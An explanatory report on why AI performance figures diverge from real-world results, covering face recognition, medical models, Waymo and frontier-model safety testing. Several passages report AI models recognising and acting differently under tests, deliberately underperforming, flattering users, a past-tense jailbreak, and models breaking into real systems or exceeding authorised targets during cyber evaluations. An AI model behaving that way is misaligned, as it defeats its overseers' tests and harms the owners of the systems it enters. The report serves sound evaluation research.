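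Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 26.5% of the institute's scenarios without written reasoning and 36.3% with it. An early version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7% and 17.1%. Opus was slightly better at recognising tests when asked directly, so its lower rates do not show that it was less able to recognise them.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models to judge 746 transcripts. The models' AUCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, compared with the 0.5 expected from guessing. Newer models from each of the three big American developers did better than older ones. The scores also depended on how the researchers asked and on which model had written the real conversations, so scores from different studies are hard to compare.

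*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) treats unprompted mentions of being tested as a lower bound on a model's awareness of the test, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Direct questions probably give something closer to an upper bound, since a model may not consider the possibility until someone asks.

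Telling a model that it is in real use does not always stop it from indicating that it is in a test. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models with such instructions still did so 15% to 55% of the time, depending on the conversation.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model's awareness that it is being tested distorts a safety test only if it changes what the model does. A model can recognise a mathematics exam, for example, and still give the same answers it would give a user. The studies by Li and colleagues and Souly and colleagues do not directly measure whether awareness changes behaviour.

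*Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) describes an experiment in which 20 models judged 32 scenarios about starting a war, ten times each with and without the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values." Across the 12,800 judgments, the sentence changed which information influenced the models' decisions. Some of the effect may come from the mention of human values rather than the mention of a test, since the sentence includes both.

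Li and colleagues cite more direct evidence from several studies in which researchers altered the internal activity associated with recognising a test. The models' safety-related behaviour changed. This shows that recognising a test can affect behaviour, but not how much it affects the results of any particular test before release.

Making a test more realistic can also change what it finds. Ahlqvist and colleagues had an AI model play the users and tools in 149 scenarios, then made its messages look more like real use. After the change, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated the test transcript as the more realistic of a pair 26% of the time, up from 10%. The figure would be about 50% if it could not tell the two apart.

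In the more realistic scenarios, Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash behaved worse and GPT-5.5 behaved better. The new scenarios were also subtler, so the results don't show that the first three had been hiding their faults. Sonnet, which had refused blunt harmful requests, complied with ones that were part of routine work. GPT-5.5 had often taken drastic steps, such as emailing a regulator, but the realistic scenarios no longer contained the situations that prompted them.

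Some evaluators now treat a model's awareness of being tested as a reason to withhold judgement. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to assess whether one frontier model was misaligned because the model mentioned being tested so often. Souly and colleagues found no sabotage in their scenarios, but warn that a model might sabotage research only when it was confident it would not be caught. A test that finds no misconduct is therefore stronger evidence against careless misconduct than against deliberate deception.

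### When the simulation was real

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases of similar severity.

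Anthropic first disclosed three of the incidents in July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It then saw them mainly as operational failures, because the models' written reasoning often referred to a simulation. By September, Anthropic thought it had relied too heavily on that reasoning. It concluded that the models had tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real, and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

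The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic reran parts of that case with stronger signs that the systems were real. The model mentioned possible harm more often but acted much as before, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated it as part of the exercise. An internal research model stopped after identifying its surroundings as real, but usually continued when Anthropic reran the test from that point.

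Anthropic's tests before release had not shown a risk of misconduct this severe, but they did contain a weak signal. The company had trained two versions of Mythos 5, and the one it released had scored slightly worse on alignment tests. The difference was within the normal variation between training runs, and employees found the released version much more usable. As had happened with GPT-4o, users' clear preference was given more weight than an uncertain warning. Anthropic now believes it was a mistake to drop some of the alignment training from the released version.

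Anthropic then built a simulated test based on the incidents. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. An automated tester was trying to provoke harm, so these rates don't apply to ordinary use. The two newer models took such actions only when their reasoning described the environment as simulated, which this time it was.

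Researchers usually worry that models behave better when they recognise a test. In Anthropic's simulated test, however, harmful actions were associated with a belief that the situation wasn't real. Recognising a test can therefore make a model look safer or more dangerous than it would be in use. The incidents point to a further risk, that a model in real use may act as though it is being tested.

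Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where people are not asking for a cyberattack and the released models have the safeguards that Anthropic removed for these tests. METR, the evaluator that ran the coding studies, has agreed to investigate independently. The UK AI Security Institute reported a separate incident in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online. The testers had deliberately given it internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

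OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. Staff saw new kinds of failure that existing tests had missed, and OpenAI suspended access. It restored limited access after improving the model's training, adding monitoring and building new tests from the failures.

After an incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, OpenAI also designed a test of whether a model will go beyond its authorised target when given a very hard or impossible task. According to OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did.

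Astra improved greatly on the test, but it is hard to know how much of that improvement would carry over to real use, because the model can recognize testing. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, said that "low rates of misbehavior here do not provide substantial evidence" about Astra's alignment, Transformer reports. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a similar caution that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

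## What caused the gaps

Most developers, sellers and operators in these cases published figures that were correct for the tests they came from. The figures misled people because the tests differed from the work the systems were meant to do. The table compares each reported figure with one from actual use, or from the closest outside test.

| System | Reported figure | Figure from use or an outside test | Kind of gap | Main cause |
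|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corsight live face recognition | 99.8% identified in an American government test (seller) | 51% identified (University of Cambridge) | Same measure, lower in use | Different people and inputs |
| Metropolitan Police live face recognition, 2019 | 0.1% error rate (operator) | 81% of matches wrong (University of Essex) | Different measures | Different totals |
| Cognitec face search | Match in over 99% of searches for people in the database (operator) | False match in 5.5% of searches for Black people not in it (National Physical Laboratory) | Different measures | Threshold |
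| Epic sepsis model, first version | AUC 0.76–0.83 (developer) | AUC 0.63 (University of Michigan) | Same measure, lower in use | Reference standard and leaked answers |
| Epic sepsis model, second version | AUC 0.83–0.86 (developer) | AUC 0.82–0.92 (Wong and colleagues) | None | – |
| Google eye disease detector | 90.3% or 97.5% sensitivity (developer) | 91.4% sensitivity (Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues) | None on accepted pictures | Rejected pictures, distant specialists |
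| Computer-aided detection in mammograms | 42% of hard cancers found with it, 32% without (researchers) | No gain in accuracy (Lehman and colleagues) | Benefit absent in use | Human use |
| Medical chatbots | 94.9% of cases, models alone (Bean and colleagues) | Under 34.5%, people using them (same study) | Different measures | Human use |
| COMPAS | AUC 0.68 (developer) | Concordance 0.66 (ProPublica) | Almost none | – |
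| PredPol | 1.4–2.2 times as many crimes as in an analyst's boxes (founders) | Under 0.5% of predictions correct (The Markup) | Different measures | Far more predictions than crimes |
| ShotSpotter | 97% accuracy (seller) | Between 13% and 95% (New York City Comptroller) | No adequate test | Missing feedback |
| Speech recognition | 5% word error rate on Switchboard (research systems) | 18% on service calls, commercial products (Szymański and colleagues) | Same measure, worse in use | Different inputs |
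| AI medical scribes | Invented content in 1.5% of sentences (vendor-linked study) | Errors in 31% of notes (Fox and colleagues) | Different measures | Reference standard |
| Coding models | SWE-bench Verified scores (developers) | About 24 points lower when maintainers judge (METR) | Different measures | Reference standard |
| Workado text detector | 98% accuracy (seller) | 53% (FTC) | No adequate test | Different inputs |
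| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | No figure for flattery (developer) | Flattery clear after two days (OpenAI) | No adequate test | No test of sycophancy |

### Causes and the checks that reveal them

The Essex Police cameras are the clearest example of how different people and inputs can change accuracy. The same software recognised 89% of known faces in recorded street video but only 51% from a working van. A small test could have revealed this difference beforehand. If 30 officers on a test watchlist had walked past the van, the system would have recognised about 27 at the higher rate and about 15 at the lower. Measuring false alerts takes far more people. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, a force needs about 30,000 passers-by without a single false alert.

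The audit of AI scribes is the clearest example of how the reference standard affects measured accuracy, since 28% or 97% of the same notes had errors depending on the reviewer's instructions. A buyer can score a sample of notes both strictly and leniently to see whether the ranking of products changes. Similarly, hospitals could have uncovered much of the sepsis dispute by scoring Epic's predictions against a clinical definition as well as billing codes.

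The Home Office's "over 99%" figure for face searches depended on the match threshold. The software reached that sensitivity only at settings that often produced false matches for Black women. Buyers should ask for the sensitivity and false positive rate for each demographic group at the threshold they intend to use.

A difference in thresholds can also look like sponsor bias. *Artificial intelligence in commercial fracture detection products*, a review of software that finds broken bones, compares four industry-funded studies with 11 others. The funded studies had higher sensitivity (94% against 89%) but lower specificity (86% against 90%). A lower threshold would produce this pattern, whereas bias in the sponsors' favor would presumably have raised both figures. The differences could also be due to chance, because the margins of error overlap.

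In Epic's first sepsis model, the answer leaked into the inputs. The model's AUC was only 0.47 on data from before doctors had ordered tests or treatment. The inputs included antibiotics, which was a reason to suspect a leak, and a hospital could have confirmed it by testing the model on old records cut off at the first order for tests or treatment. Coding benchmarks have a related fault when a model has seen the answers in training. Testers can avoid this by writing new tasks after training ends.

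In the chatbot experiment, the largest cause of the gap was how people used the output, and tests with simulated patients missed much of this effect. The reliable check is a trial with the intended users and a control group that uses whatever people use now.

ShotSpotter is the clearest case of missing feedback, because officers usually could not tell what had made a noise. Testers can solve this problem by planting known cases, such as gunshots fired at recorded times or errors inserted into a doctor's notes. They cannot test crime forecasts this way, because they cannot plant burglaries.

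A test done before deployment cannot detect later changes. EuroSCORE, the heart surgery model, increasingly overestimated deaths as the real death rate fell. Hospitals therefore have to repeat the test on recent patients and know which software version they are testing. *Transforming Stroke Diagnosis with Artificial Intelligence*, a review of four commercial products, notes that a newer version has often replaced the software by the time a study of it appears. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device*, which covers 36 commercial products for reading eye images, found that only 35 of 131 studies reported the version.

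If a buyer had asked for the study behind a claim such as Workado's 98%, they could have found out that there was no adequate test. Medical devices are not always better documented. According to *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, makers reported a clinical performance study for 505 of 903 devices. For 218 they said they had done none, and for the other 180 they did not say whether they had done one. Only 12 of the 505 studies were reported as randomised. A device without a clinical study may still work, but a buyer has little basis for predicting how well.

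### What would have closed each gap

The Metropolitan Police's 0.1% and its reviewers' 81% differ only because the two sides divided by different totals. The COMPAS dispute is harder to settle because Northpointe and ProPublica could agree on every count and still disagree about what makes a test fair.

Updates fixed some faults, including much of the leak in Epic's sepsis model and most of the sentences Whisper invented in one set of recordings. In the Thai clinics, the problems came mostly from the service around the model, so better lighting and a nearby specialist would probably have helped patients more than another percentage point of sensitivity.

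### Whether these cases are typical

Most of these systems became well known because someone suspected a problem and investigated. Even if only 5% of 1,000 AI products had serious gaps, journalists and researchers could find 50 bad examples. The cases are therefore evidence of how gaps arise, but not of how common they are.

Systematic reviews offer better evidence on that question because they collect every published study that meets set criteria, whether or not the system did well. *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) compared the accuracy of 86 algorithms for reading medical images on the developers' own data and on outside data. The algorithms came from studies published between 2015 and April 2021.

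Seventy of the 86 algorithms (81%) did worse on outside data. Forty-two (49%) lost at least 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, equivalent to an AUC falling from 0.90 to 0.85, and 21 (24%) lost at least 0.10. If outside data moved scores up or down at random, about 43 algorithms would have done worse, so 70 is strong evidence of a systematic loss. None of the study characteristics examined was associated with the size of the drop, so a buyer could not have used them to predict which algorithms would perform as well on outside data.

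Kelly, Judge and colleagues (2022), in *Radiology artificial intelligence*, found similar results. In 77 studies that allowed a direct comparison, performance fell by an average of 6% on outside data, ranging from a 4% gain to a 44% loss. In 17 of them (22%), it fell by more than 10%. The two reviews cover overlapping years and probably share many studies, so together they provide little more evidence than one review would.

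Both probably underestimate the typical loss. Kelly and colleagues suspect that disappointing results often go unpublished, and only 169 of the 535 studies in their full review used outside data. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* suggests that teams with better algorithms may also be more willing to test them on outside data. Yu and colleagues add that outside datasets are usually small, and that a higher score on them can be a sign of leaked data or unrepresentative patients.

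Newer reviews also tend to find modest average losses, with large differences between studies:

- *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* found only six suitable studies. All six models did somewhat worse on outside data, and the largest drops were often in specificity, which means more false alarms.
- *Diagnostic Performance of Machine Learning for Systemic Lupus Erythematosus* reports an average sensitivity of 92% in studies with only internal tests and 90% in those with outside tests. But the range expected in a new setting ran from 32% to 99%.
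- *Imaging-Based AI for Predicting Pathological Complete Response in Esophageal Cancer* covers models that predict from scans whether treatment before surgery has eliminated a tumour. Average sensitivity was 77% in internal tests and 73% in outside ones. AUCs on outside data declined between 2019 and 2026 while internal ones rose slightly.

The lupus figures compare different algorithms, so the two-point difference does not measure how one algorithm's accuracy changes at a new hospital. *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* lists results for individual models. Several that used brain scans or recordings of brain activity kept nearly all their accuracy. The AUC of one that used speech fell from 0.98 to 0.78, and the accuracy of one that used handwriting and movement fell from about 82% to between 38% and 65% on languages left out of its training. The size of the drop may therefore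 depend heavily on how much the input changes between settings.

### Epic's other models

These reviews mostly cover research algorithms, which may never go on sale. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, instead collected the published outside tests of one seller's products. This is the Northwell Health review that produced the average of 0.65 for the first sepsis model. It also covers models that attracted much less attention:

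| What the model predicts | Epic's AUC | AUC in outside tests | Outside studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration in hospital | 0.80 | 0.79 | 7 |
| Death in intensive care | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 5 |
| Sepsis, first version | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 3 |
| Need for end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 | 3 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 2 |

Two of Epic's figures almost exactly matched field performance, and a third was close. The sepsis model had one of the three large gaps, so it was not representative of Epic's products as a whole, though it was not an isolated case.

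The end-of-life comparison may be unfair to Epic. Two of the three outside studies included only cancer patients, who are more alike than patients in general, which lowers the AUC. In the third study, of more than 215,000 people aged 65 or older, the AUC was 0.82. That is still below Epic's 0.89, but the gap is about half as large.

Averages can also hide poor results at individual hospitals. The deterioration model matched Epic's figure overall, but its AUC ranged from 0.72 to 0.85 even excluding studies restricted to Covid patients. The old sepsis model's AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across 11 sites, all below Epic's range. A hospital considering the deterioration model would still need to test it locally, while one considering the old sepsis model had good reason to expect it to perform worse than Epic reported.

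### Waymo's crash record

Waymo develops and operates driverless taxis, and its reported figures come from real roads. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that, by the company's count, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse.

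Waymo's safety dashboard, with data to March 2026, reports a 94% reduction in serious crashes, or 47 fewer than human drivers would have had. That implies about three crashes instead of 50. Chance alone could not plausibly explain this difference, but Waymo does the analysis itself, including the estimate for human drivers.

That estimate is difficult because people and companies report different things. About half of human drivers' crashes are never reported to the police, while until 2025 American rules required companies to report even a scraped undercarriage. In *Rise of the machines*, a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the companies' crash reports and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each incident. They excluded 78% of the incidents as too minor.

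IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same areas. The injury crash rate was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure for a longer period. The reduction in crashes ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco. In Austin the rate was 4% higher, but the sample there was small.

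The agreement is encouraging, but the study was not fully independent of Waymo, which supplied the mileage needed to calculate a rate. Other operators do not publish enough data for the same check. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out that driverless cars often travel empty, so fewer people can be hurt. This affects the 81% figure for injuries more than the 68% figure for all crashes.

The newspaper also notes that Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways during the study. Teoh and colleagues therefore excluded human drivers' freeway crashes and miles. This makes the comparison fair for city streets, but it provides no evidence about freeways, where Waymo began carrying passengers in California in November 2025.

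On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Three had entered an active construction closure, and another had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. Similar incidents in May had led to corrective measures, but the state's regulator said the cars kept entering construction zones.

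Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's constantly changing software makes it hard to draw firm conclusions from past miles. The crash figures also leave out dangerous behaviour that doesn't cause a crash. Waymo said nobody was hurt and nothing was hit in the November incidents, so they would not have raised its injury crash rate.

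## What the cases imply for tests of frontier models before release

Waymo's cars and Epic's sepsis model each have one task, and somebody eventually records whether there was a crash or a case of sepsis. Even so, Epic's first model had been on sale for about three years when the Michigan team published its test. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, have no single task because their users decide what to ask. Nobody can safely try out some of the outcomes that matter most, such as help with a biological weapon. If buyers and developers misjudged narrow products, they should find general models harder to judge.

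This argument is plausible, but it rests on an analogy between frontier models and the earlier products. The two differ in several ways, some of which make frontier models easier to check.

### The evaluation gap

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion from research on general-purpose models in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts helped to prepare. They describe an "evaluation gap", in which pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the real world.

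Many benchmarks do not measure the ability they are meant to measure. For example, a model can often get multiple-choice questions right by using shortcuts. Benchmarks can also miss faults that appear in conversation. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which researchers retrained language models to sound warmer. The retrained models were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores were similar to those of more reliable models.

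Testers also can't anticipate every way a model might fail. In some experiments, rewording a harmful request in the past tense was enough to get around a model's safety training. Bengio and colleagues therefore warn that a risk may be high even if a red team, a group that deliberately looks for faults, has not found it.

A small gap can matter more for safety than for ordinary accuracy. The radiology algorithms in the last section lost an average of 6% on outside data, which many hospitals could tolerate. But if a safeguard blocks 99.9% of dangerous requests in tests and 99% in use, its accuracy has fallen by less than one percentage point, while ten times as many of them get through.

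### When a low score is the dangerous error

Companies that sell AI products gain from tests that exaggerate what the products can do. Frontier developers gain from such tests too when they advertise coding scores. When they test whether a model could help someone build a weapon, however, a low score is the convenient one, because a high score may commit them to stronger safeguards or a delay. The same fault in a test can therefore be harmless in one setting and dangerous in the other:

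| Fault in the test | Effect on the score | If the test measures a useful ability | If it measures a dangerous ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model saw the answers in training | Too high | Buyers expect too much | Developers take unneeded precautions |
| The scoring rejects correct answers | Too low | Buyers expect too little | Developers miss a danger |
| The model gets too little time or poor tools | Too low | Buyers expect too little | Developers miss a danger |
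| The model deliberately underperforms | Too low | Buyers expect too little | Developers miss a danger |

The effect is reversed in tests of good behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests. A model that has seen the test questions in training may look safer than it is.

Language models can often detect when they are being tested, and researchers have observed them deliberately underperforming in experiments, which is known as sandbagging. The narrow products don't have this problem, since ShotSpotter's microphones, for example, cannot detect a test. This strengthens the argument from the earlier cases.

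Tests can also become too easy. METR, the non-profit that ran the coding studies, measures tasks by how long they would take a person and estimates the length at which a model has a 50% chance of success. The Decoder reports that METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was at the upper end of what it could measure, because only five of its 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more. Such a test can show that a model is very capable but not how capable. Anthropic had the same difficulty in its August 2026 risk report, which assesses the dangers its models pose. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's best tests of whether models could automate AI research could no longer measure further gains, so it was less confident in rating that risk as low.

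### What developers can learn after release

Frontier developers have an advantage over most sellers in the earlier cases because they hold records of what their models do. OpenAI noticed GPT-4o's flattery within two days, and it can compare its forecasts of misconduct with millions of real replies. ShotSpotter had to wait for police to report mistakes, and officers often did not know whether the system had made one.

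These records show what a model wrote, but not whether a user followed its medical advice or what someone did with its answer about a dangerous chemical. They are also useful only if somebody reviews them. In its August report, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, a type of filter. The gap affected the company's assessment of chemical and biological risks. Even if a test before release shows that a safeguard works, the safeguard may not stay in place afterward.

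Companies also use models internally before releasing them. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that a model may already be helping to build its successor while the public knows only the previous generation. A test just before public release comes too late for risks that arise inside the company.

### How much a clean test can rule out

Suppose a model fails each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent. The probability that it passes all n trials is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this probability to 5%:

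(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

This is the 95% upper bound. If the true failure rate were higher, a clean result would occur less than 5% of the time.

| Trials without a failure | Highest compatible failure rate | Failures at that rate in ten million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100,000 |
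| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 |

After 3,000 trials without a failure, a developer can't rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, which would mean 10,000 failures in ten million uses. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero. GPT-5.4, for example, passed OpenAI's hard prompts on extremism but failed 4.6 times per 100,000 replies in real use. Even 3,000 test trials on ordinary conversations, all without a failure, could not have ruled out a rate about 20 times as high.

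The bound also assumes that the trials resemble real use. If testers make 3,000 prompts by rewording 30 scenarios, and the model responds the same way to every version of a scenario, they have in effect run only 30 trials, and the bound is nearly 1 in 10.

Tests that leave out some kinds of use are a worse problem. Suppose a test omits 1% of what people do with the model, and the model fails in a tenth of those cases. In ten million uses, the omitted cases alone would produce 10,000 failures, and running more trials on the other 99% would not reveal them.

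Requests from people who want a harmful answer also don't behave like random trials, because these people can keep trying. If each new wording has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of getting past a safeguard, someone who tries 1,000 wordings has a 63% chance of succeeding. Testers can partly compensate by using prompts that are harder than ordinary requests. If a model passes those, its failure rate on easier requests of the same kind is probably below the bound.

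Waiting does not solve the problem for rare catastrophes. The same calculation, applied to events over time, gives an upper bound on the yearly rate of three divided by the number of years without an event. Three years without a catastrophe are compatible with a rate of one a year. Showing that the rate is below one a century would take 300 years without one, and developers replace their models within months. Waymo can assess its rate of serious crashes because human drivers have enough of them to provide a baseline, but there is no such baseline for a disaster that has never happened.

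Developers have to rely instead on indirect evidence, such as whether a model has the necessary abilities, how often near misses occur and whether several safeguards would have to fail together. This evidence can justify more confidence than the bound alone, but only if the assumptions behind it hold, so outsiders need to be able to examine those assumptions.

### METR's checks on Anthropic

METR has checked Anthropic's models and risk reports several times in 2026, with very different access:

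| What METR checked | What it had to work with | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 before release (September) | Ten business days of access to the model, scores on 212 benchmarks from Anthropic, a questionnaire and an interview | Could review and edit |
| The risk report's section on misalignment (October) | Anthropic's internal version of the report | Could redact or veto, but made no redactions |
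| The risk report's section on automated research (November) | The private version of the report and extensive internal data | Could redact non-public information |

METR (2026) ran a few tests of its own on Mythos 5.1 but based its assessment mainly on information from Anthropic, the developer, and on background knowledge about earlier models. This was more independent checking than ShotSpotter's consultants did when they checked the company's arithmetic against its own records, but much less than the Michigan researchers could do with complete hospital records.

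METR (2026) also tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its November release, under an unpaid agreement that again let Anthropic review and edit the summary. METR judged the model a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, relying mainly on one task and on information from Anthropic.

The October review had narrower access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* relatively lightweight because they worked only from the company's report. They made minor changes after feedback from Anthropic but did not alter any conclusions.

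The November review is the clearest example of what an outside check can add. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". But in the confidential version of its report, according to Brinsa, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures from that version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

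METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. People who read only the public report had little chance of noticing the problem. "Not yet by a factor of 2" accurately summarized an estimate just below two, but left out how close to two and how uncertain the estimate was.

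On the same day, METR published a broader study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Most of the team believed that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. According to the study, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

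METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, which is much better than silent editing. But readers still had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal", as Brinsa quotes it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other laboratories go faster.

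Both concerns are reasonable, and there are alternatives besides publishing everything. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, suggests that Congress obtain the full report. A public body that could read the evidence in confidence would not have to rely on a single evaluator chosen by the developer.

Another weakness is that the November review came out almost four months after the date of the models it covers. A check this late can correct the record and improve the next assessment, but it cannot inform the decision to use those models. Such corrections seem possible, since METR (2026) found in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and expected the company to revise the public version.

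### Thresholds, baselines and forecasts

Outsiders could challenge Anthropic partly because it had published a threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the redacted evidence. She concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Earlier that week, Anthropic had said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, in a securities filing.

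Whether a model crosses the threshold also depends on the baseline. METR's comparison begins in March 2024, while Anthropic's policy uses the fastest sustained earlier rate. If that rate was 20% higher than the average in METR's comparison period, METR's factor of two becomes 1.67 under the policy. Brinsa reports that a relatively slow stretch before late 2025 may have made Anthropic's later acceleration look larger. As with police face recognition, the two sides need to agree on a denominator before they can compare results.

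For each safety test, developers could publish the number of trials, the kinds of prompts, the number of failures and the result that would stop a release. "No failures in 3,000 trials based on 30 scenarios" is much more informative than "passed".

Developers could also publish forecasts before release and score them afterwards, as OpenAI has begun to do for common kinds of misconduct. A forecast is most useful when it can be proved clearly wrong. Mowshowitz reports that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, well below METR's later estimate of about two. Readers could use a public record of many forecasts to judge whose predictions deserve trust, since one miss does not discredit a forecaster. Such a record would be less helpful for catastrophes, where developers could forecast only warning signs such as attempted misuse or safeguard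 failures.

### The case for developers' own tests

Developers have good reasons to do much of the testing themselves. They can test a model throughout its training, run versions without safeguards and compare its behaviour with private usage records. An outsider with ten days of access can do little of this. Some results could also help people who want to misuse a model. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives this as one reason for letting selected evaluators see information that the company does not publish. By October, Anthropic had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's.

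The record doesn't support dismissing developers' figures either. Google's eye disease detector, COMPAS and Epic's second sepsis model all performed about as well in outside tests as their developers had reported. OpenAI published forecasts that turned out badly, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real systems. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. This caution was probably inconvenient for the developers.

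Outside testers also make mistakes, as ProPublica did when it kept too many reoffenders in its sample. The main advantage of an outside check is that someone with different incentives can question the developer's choices. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the companies they assess. But even an evaluator with no financial stake is not fully independent if the company can choose its evaluator and remove evidence from the published report.

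### What the law requires

American law already forbids companies to advertise accuracy they cannot support. The FTC enforced this rule against Workado, which advertised its text detector as 98% accurate when it scored 53% in independent testing. Workado must have reliable evidence when it makes a claim, keep that evidence, tell eligible customers about the settlement and report on its compliance for several years. Each violation of the final order can cost the company up to $53,088.

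The FTC brought a similar case against IntelliVision, a seller of face recognition software, in December 2024. It alleged that the company lacked adequate evidence that its software was among the most accurate on the market and free of racial and gender bias. IntelliVision also said it had trained the software on millions of faces, but the FTC said the training images showed about 100,000 people. Both companies settled, so no court ruled on the allegations.

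The ban on deceptive claims applies to frontier developers too, but the detailed duties in these orders bind only the companies that signed them. The ban also concerns what a company says, so if a developer publishes no figure for a risk, the FTC has no accuracy claim to check. OpenAI, for example, published no figure for flattery.

The European Union goes further by requiring tests. Under its AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must evaluate them, including by trying to provoke failures. They must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the Act as adopted allows the European Commission to impose fines from August 2026. A voluntary code of practice describes how companies can comply. Bengio and colleagues report that more than two dozen companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had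 signed it by December 2025.

In the United States, the closest equivalent is California's SB 53, in force since January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and, when they release a new frontier model, summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. They must also disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, but they don't have to use any. The law's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk resembles the FTC's rule on advertising and has an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

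Federal testing of frontier models remains voluntary, so a developer can refuse a test and release its model anyway. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, published on the OECD's AI policy site, describes a June 2026 executive order that set up a voluntary framework for this testing. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also has voluntary testing agreements with Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI.
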